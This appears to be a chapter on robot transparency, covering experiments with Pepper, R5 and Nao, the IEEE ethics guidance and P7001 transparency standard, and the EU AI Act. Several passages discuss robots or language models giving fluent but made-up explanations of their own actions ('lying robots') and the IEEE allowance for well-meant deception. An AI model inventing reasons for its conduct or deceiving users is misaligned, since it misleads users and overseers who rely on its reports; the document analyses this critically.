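If the hint from the pilot is right, whether showing a robot's goals defeats the purpose of showing them depends on whether people were crediting Pepper with plans or with feelings. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites studies in which people rated robots high on agency but low on experience, the capacity to feel. So the display may have raised the agency rating, which tends to be high for robots anyway. It may even have made that rating more accurate, since Pepper does select actions to pursue goals, though somebody wrote those goals for it. A rise in perceived experience would be more worrying, because someone who thinks a robot can suffer has a reason not to switch it off.

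Questionnaires may not detect such a rise. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* suggests that people hesitate to say a robot has feelings partly because saying so seems to break a social norm. Their behaviour could then show more than their answers do, which is a good reason for the behavioural experiments that Bryson planned.

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* that making a robot's software hierarchy explicit makes it difficult to think of the robot as having humanlike mental states. Theodorou similarly reports in his thesis that people with live transparency information saw the robots as less anthropomorphic in all three of his robot studies. The phone experiment supports this only in part. Several people without the app called R5 "he" and nobody with it did, but app users also rated the robot as more alive. The paper reports that they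 saw it as less organic too, though that difference was well within what chance could produce. The "thinking" result from the 2017 video experiment did not reappear.

These results fit best with the view that a live display makes a robot look busier and more purposeful. They provide little evidence that the display makes people think the robot feels anything.

### What other laboratories found

Telling people what a robot lacks has a clearer effect than showing them what it is doing. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Some of the children learned that Nao lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, and the human capacities for forming an identity and understanding others. These children saw Nao as less humanlike and trusted it less.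 Earlier research had suggested that telling children a robot was mechanical made no such difference. Children may accept that a robot has motors inside and still think it likes them unless someone tells them it doesn't.

In *Getting to know Pepper*, by contrast, Rossi, Holthaus and colleagues (2018) found that secondary school pupils trusted the robot more after each step in learning what it could do: a video, a live meeting and a programming task. Familiarity alone might have produced this increase. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that did not reach its goal in the way they expected, and trust stayed stable when the robot explained why.

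Higher trust in a robot is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. A child who stops confiding in Nao may have learned something true about the robot, but has become too distrustful if they also stop believing its correct answers in a maths lesson. To tell warranted distrust from excessive distrust, researchers have to compare people's trust with what the robot can actually do.

In 2023, researchers showed women with children online videos of different versions of a medical robot. Some versions were designed to be more transparent, but understanding stayed low. Such studies are hard to compare, partly because each has tended to measure transparency in its own way. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) offers a common scale, developed with 1,223 participants, that covers explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding". However, the scale measures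 how transparent a robot seems, and in Wortham's experiments people's sense that they understood a robot was a poor guide to how accurately they understood it.

Two recent studies used Pepper's tablet. In *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) studied conversations in which the tablet showed the words Pepper had recognised. Over time, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures. Wortham suspected the reverse with the bee-like cover. In two exchanges that Rudaz and Licoppe analysed closely, people accepted something Pepper did, such as a handshake, but treated it as a mistake once they read in the transcript that Pepper had misheard them. Rudaz and Licoppe warn designers that a transcript can have such unintended consequences. From Bryson's point of view, this could equally be a success, since the transcript corrected people's belief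 that Pepper had understood them. Either way, the display made the conversation less smooth.

In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) used Pepper to report on a second robot as it fetched things from another room. Each of 30 people tried the system with and without Pepper's spoken and visual updates. People attended to the task 84.6% of the time with the updates and 15.8% of the time without them, and 83% preferred having them. The task took about as long either way.

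The size of the change in attention is not very surprising, because without the updates people had hardly anything related to the task to look at. The condition with updates also gave people some control. When the fetching robot failed, Pepper asked them whether it should try again, whereas in the other condition it recovered without asking. People may have liked being consulted as much as being informed. As in the Pepper pilot, the study measured how clear and dependable the system seemed to people, not how accurately they could describe it.

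### When nobody has written the plan

R5, Pepper and the fetching robot could all show their goals or stages because people had written these down in advance. Rotsidis and his co-authors point out that a POSH plan is easy to draw because its priorities form a fixed hierarchy. R5's display and behaviour both come from its plan, so when the Detect Human box lights up, the planner is using that entry to choose the robot's next action.

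A learned policy has no such entries, so ABOD3 would have nothing to draw. The policy is a program, usually a neural network, that training has adjusted until it turns sensor readings into useful movements. The designers choose what the training rewards, but they don't write a list of drives, and what the policy learns is stored as many numbers without names or priorities. A second program could watch the policy and guess its current goal, but people would then see that guess, which could be wrong.

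Designers can keep a hand-written layer on top of a learned policy. Zhao and colleagues defined seven states for a robot that fetches objects, including "searching", "grasping" and "recovering", and did not display the details of its movement. A learned policy could do the grasping without any change to the display. The user would still know what stage the robot had reached, but not why its arm moved in a particular way.

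A language model can write a plan in ordinary words, which seems to solve the problem of labels, but how far people can rely on the plan depends on how the robot uses it. If a controller carries out the written steps one at a time, a display of the current step is as accurate as R5's, although it doesn't explain why the model chose those steps. If a separate policy moves the robot and the language model only comments on it, the comments may be fluent but wrong. Páez describes an early version of this, called "AI rationalization", in which a program explains an action as if a human had performed it, without trying to describe the real decision. He accepts that this may make a robot easier to deal with, but says "in a sense, we have created lying robots".

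People wrote the states in Zhao and colleagues' system by hand, so its results can't show whether a plan from a language model would help. Wortham's finding that speech raises people's confidence suggests a test. One group would see the plan that controls the robot, another would see no plan, and a third would see a plausible plan unrelated to the robot's behaviour. If the third group felt they understood the robot as well as the first did but predicted its next move no better than the second, the display would be misleading them.

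## The IEEE's ethical design guidance and its transparency standard (from 2016)

The Bath researchers decided for themselves what R5 should show, but a company that sells robots needs a target to design to, and its customers need a way to check whether the company has met it. In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Wi-Fi standard, began work on ethical guidance for autonomous systems and on a standard for their transparency. Bryson worked mainly on the guidance, while Wortham and Theodorou helped write the standard.

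### Bryson's part

From 2016 to 2019 Bryson co-chaired the affective computing committee of the IEEE's Global Initiative, a volunteer programme on the ethics of autonomous systems. Her co-chair was the philosopher John Sullins, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin was a founding co-chair. Affective computing covers machines that recognise, imitate or influence emotions. The committee wrote a chapter of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition appeared in 2019. The chapter credits 21 contributors, so nobody can safely attribute a particular sentence to Bryson. However, its description of machines as "authored, designed, and built deliberately" is very close to her argument.

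Bryson and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, made the case for ethical standards in *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017). They explain that a standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, so a maker can show that it has complied. One of the few standards that already dealt with robot ethics was the British BS 8611, which lists 20 ethical hazards and ways to reduce them.

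Their case study was P7001, the IEEE's draft standard on transparency. The standard was based on what they called the "radical proposition" that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. They expected accident investigators to use something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and wrote that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without one. They also noted that designers and operators ultimately determine what such a system does, so calling it "autonomous" does not make it responsible.

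P7001 grew out of the guidance on general principles. Winfield (2016) co-chaired the committee on those principles and later chaired the group that wrote the standard. The 2017 article describes both its authors as involved in P7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the draft, lists 13 authors. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), the finished document, lists 21. Bryson is on neither list, but Wortham and Theodorou are on both. Bryson may well have contributed to the early discussions, but others are credited with the text.

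### Machines that simulate emotion

A machine that seems to have feelings is especially likely to produce the reaction Bryson saw around Cog. Her committee accepts that simulated emotions can be useful, and may even be essential for people to work with some machines. But it worries that people will not realise that engineers can separate these emotions from the rest of the machine, or remove them.

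The committee recommends that makers not market commercial systems as persons and that the law not treat them as persons. It also says makers should be as transparent as possible about a system's manufactured nature, "at least at point of sale and in available documentation". Some systems, such as those for emotional therapy, may need to be opaque during use, which the committee allows as long as responsible parties can inspect them.

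This minimum is low, because a relative or a care home buys the robot, and a patient with dementia may never see the shop or the manual. The exception for therapy also assumes that emotional engagement requires concealment, which Bryson wanted to test by experiment. The short experiment with R5 at the science centre gave no sign that it does, so it would be reasonable to ask makers for evidence before they use the exception.

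The committee makes similar demands of systems that subtly steer people's behaviour, or "nudge" them. Users should have to opt in, and the system should keep a log so that they can learn how, why and by whom they were nudged. Designers of caring robots should publicly acknowledge that owners may become attached to the robots.

The committee is more permissive about deception. It says deception may be acceptable when it benefits the person deceived, for example in search and rescue or in the care of children and old people, if the designer justifies it and an outside authority certifies the justification. The EPSRC principle forbids deception that exploits vulnerable users, so well-meant deception does not strictly break it, but children and old people are among those it was most obviously meant to protect. Arkin wrote or co-wrote every paper in the further reading for this recommendation,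 which suggests that the recommendation owes more to him than to Bryson.

An earlier draft of the IEEE's *Affective Computing* chapter warned more bluntly that synthetic emotions may deceive people into "false identification" with AI, leading them to put too much time, money, trust and emotion into it. In the 2019 edition, this warning became a question about whether easier access to such systems will prompt "unforeseen patterns of identification". The draft also recommended that users opt in to deception and know the context in which it might happen, but the final version omits this condition. The committee gives no reason for these changes. They may reflect how little anyone had measured these effects, or the compromises of a large group.

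Both versions state that no one can, in any coherent sense, make an engineered machine suffer, because engineers could avoid or undo any such state. This doesn't follow, because a machine could still be in a state that an engineer could have prevented. The premise does imply that the engineer would be responsible for that state, which is closer to Bryson's usual argument.

### Five groups and five levels

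P7001 defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and meaningful to the recipient. Theodorou and colleagues had earlier defined transparency as a mechanism that is always available. Under the IEEE definition, transparency can also include a manual or a record of a design decision, because the designers may supply the information.

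Winfield and colleagues distinguish five groups of people with different needs: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For every level above 0, an assessor only has to check whether the system has a specified property. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system would already have or could easily add, and deliberately set the higher levels beyond ordinary practice.

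The 2021 paper gives shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
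| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes level 5 for users as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context, so the drafters apparently filled the gap later.

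The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot reaches level 4 only if it also meets levels 1 to 3. This makes sense because each level adds to the same evidence. A logged reason for braking is not much use without a record of what was in front of the car. The users' levels are separate aids. A maker can provide level 2, a simulation, without level 1, a written manual, because someone who can try out the simulation may not need the manual. An assessor therefore has to list every user level a system meets, since the highest level alone would not show whether it has a manual.

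A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The drafters advise makers to use an ethical risk assessment, such as the one in BS 8611, to choose higher levels. Makers can use the scales to assess an existing product or to specify a new one. When specifying a new product, they should also explain why they consider the higher levels unnecessary.

In the paper's example specification, an imaginary company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides against a "why" function because the robot will have only a few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds. R5 also had only a few behaviours and a flashing light, and most people who watched it without the display could not say what it was doing. A real company should test whether hospital staff can tell what the robot is doing from its lights and sounds before relying on this justification.

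### The robot teddy bear

RoboTED, the paper's other example, is an imaginary teddy bear that talks through an online chatbot. Its eyes are cameras that let it recognise faces, and it can shuffle and crawl. The risk assessment found that people could trip over it and that its batteries could overheat. It also found that a child might become addicted to the bear, trust it too much or believe that it cares for them, that hackers might get into it, and that it had no log for investigating an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log.

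| Group | Level | What the bear's maker provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks and how to reduce them, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | An announcement by the bear that it is a robot whenever it starts or wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it |
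| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of what the bear sensed, what people told it to do and what it did |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed that an autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The announcement follows this rule and puts the EPSRC principle into practice, but it probably does little to reduce the risk that the child will think the bear cares for them. The experiment with Nao by van Straten and colleagues suggests that children need to hear what a robot lacks, not just that it is a machine. The more useful warning is in the parents' manual, so it helps only if parents read it and talk to the child.

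Level 2 for investigators also has an important gap. If the bear frightened a child with something it said, an investigator could learn from the log what the bear had heard and how it had replied, but not why it replied that way. This falls short of Bryson and Winfield's proposition that people should always be able to find out why. The log might also contain recordings of the child's voice and face, which would put the child's privacy at risk even though they are the evidence an investigator would most want.

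### How R5 would score

ABOD3, the Bath group's live display, does not fit easily on the users' scale. The visualisation in level 2 shows how a robot would behave, whereas ABOD3 shows what the robot is doing now. Level 3 requires an explanation of the previous action on request, but someone watching ABOD3 would have to work out for themselves that, for example, R5 turned because Emergency Avoid had taken over. The later description of level 5 comes closest, although ABOD3 does not adapt to the user.

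On a strict reading, then, R5 might not reach any level for users with the display that nearly doubled people's accuracy, but it would reach level 1 with a leaflet describing its six drives. The Bath experiments never compared the display with such a leaflet, so there is no evidence for or against this ranking.

R5's score for accident investigators would be even odder, at 0. Its log records decisions and the sensor checks behind them, and ABOD3 can replay it, which covers much of what levels 3 to 5 require. But level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings, which R5 lacks, and the levels are cumulative.

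An assessor using P7001 checks whether a feature exists, while Wortham measured whether people understood the robot. Even people with the display scored far below the maximum in his study, which shows that providing a feature does not guarantee that people will understand the robot. The standard's definition requires information to be meaningful to the person who gets it. Giving typical users a short questionnaire like Wortham's would be a practical way to check that.

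### The drafters' difficulties

Neural networks were among the hardest problems that Winfield and colleagues report. An engineer can inspect every number in a network and still not understand how it will behave, so the drafters were unsure whether to call such a system transparent. They also admit that some of the higher levels require techniques that are not ready for use. They argue that assessing learning systems is still worthwhile, especially if it exposes gaps in the systems' transparency. That is a good reason to publish low scores, though assessment alone does not make a system more transparent.

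The drafters also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation. Users may not understand a log, but an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. Winikoff and colleagues consider P7001 fairly limited on explainability and propose a complementary scoresheet. It covers how well a system works, whether it can answer "why not?", how reliable its explanations are, and what its makers do to ensure that reliability.

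Reliability is the most serious of these omissions. P7001's definition requires honesty, but simply checking that a robot has a "why" function would not show whether the robot makes up its reasons. A robot that uses a language model to comment on its own behaviour could easily make up plausible ones.

The drafters cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a model made people too confident in it. Wortham had a similar worry about talking robots. The drafters offer no specific remedy for over-confidence, and adding more explanation could make it worse.

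Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy. Keeping a design secret is often a first defence against attackers, and an explanation from RoboTED might reveal something personal about the child. The drafters want makers to use risk assessments and existing security standards to decide how much a system should disclose. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the maker, who may have other reasons for secrecy.

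Writing one standard for everything from care robots to loan software caused other difficulties. The drafters could not always foresee why someone would want a piece of information, or whether text, speech, a diagram or an alarm would suit them best. They hoped others would write more precise versions for particular fields, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on.

### Is one level for one group enough?

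It is too low as a pass mark. The drafters expect nearly all of today's robots to come with a manual, so almost any robot could comply without changing. A security robot with a good manual for its operator could comply while providing no information to the people it films.

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and write that its maker should report the result for each group. They also have a good reason not to set one higher requirement for every system, since a music recommender does not need the same recorder as a self-driving car. The five results together are useful, but a buyer is more likely to see only the word "compliant".

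A better minimum would require level 1 for the general public and for one other group. This would cost little for most robots, and it would protect people who never chose to deal with the robot. Regulators and large buyers such as hospitals could set higher levels for particular kinds of system.

### Records in place of explanations

Bryson has since argued that opaque learning need not prevent accountability, as long as makers document how they build, test and run a system. Her argument is easiest to follow if accountability is understood as a matter between people. A court deciding whether a company was careless can ask where its training data came from, what its tests found, who approved the release and what the company did about complaints. The company can answer these questions without understanding what each number in the network does. Similarly, regulators have approved drugs on the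 evidence of trials before anyone knew how the drugs worked.

P7001 partly takes the same approach. At its higher levels, certifiers can see the source and contents of a learning system's training data, and lawyers can see records of the company's quality management and ethical oversight. These requirements apply equally to a hand-written plan and a neural network.

The main objection is that such records show how careful the maker was, but not why the system treated a particular person as it did. If a carefully built system refuses someone a loan and nobody can give the reason, that person has little to contest. An accident investigator may have perfect records of a car's development and still be unable to tell whether the same crash will happen again. The maker also writes the records itself and tests only the situations it has thought of.

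The law could meet part of this objection by making companies liable for harm whether or not anyone can explain it. Companies would then have a reason to avoid systems they do not understand, and victims could get compensation, though not an explanation. Good records therefore seem enough for deciding who is responsible, but they are not enough for challenging a decision or for helping the person in the room with a robot understand what it is doing.

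### The standard and European law in 2026

The IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Its number, IEEE 7001-2021, uses the year of approval. The standard is free to download. It was still active in 2026, and the American National Standards Institute's web store listed no amendments or corrections.

The versions for particular fields do not seem to have followed, as the IEEE's page lists no other projects or standards from the working group. The IEEE has produced other documents on machines that imitate empathy. Its *PARs Under Development* lists them as a 2024 standard and a 2026 recommended practice for general-purpose AI in partner roles. Their subject is closer to that of Bryson's committee than to P7001's.

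It is harder to tell who uses IEEE 7001. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents it as a complement to the association's ethics certification work, which includes the CertifAIEd programme and its coverage of transparency. The standard is also listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Neither source shows that a company has used it to assess a real product, and both worked examples in the 2021 paper are imaginary. Companies may use it internally without publishing the results.

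Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. What is obvious to a buyer, however, may not be obvious to a patient with dementia. The requirement is close to the EPSRC principle and to level 1 for the general public. The Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European Commission began work in November 2025 on a voluntary code of practice on marking such output.

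The EU's Joint Research Centre lists further requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. These are closer to what P7001 offers certifiers and investigators, and to Bryson's argument about records. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028.

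To be legally presumed to meet the Act, a company needs to follow harmonised standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Meeting the IEEE standard does not give it that presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first harmonised standards were due in 2026, after which the Commission would assess whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal.

European standards could still draw on the IEEE's work. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a Joint Research Centre report, compared the draft of P7001 with the proposed Act. They found the draft's measures for users highly relevant to human oversight, and its guidance on logging valuable for record-keeping. But they warned that some of the highest levels might depend on experimental methods, whereas the Commission had asked for consolidated, robust ones. The drafters had deliberately set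 those levels ahead of current practice, which made the standard more ambitious but less suitable as a basis for law. The European committee on AI standards has since adopted a separate international document on transparency, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), which classifies the kinds of information different people may need about an AI system.
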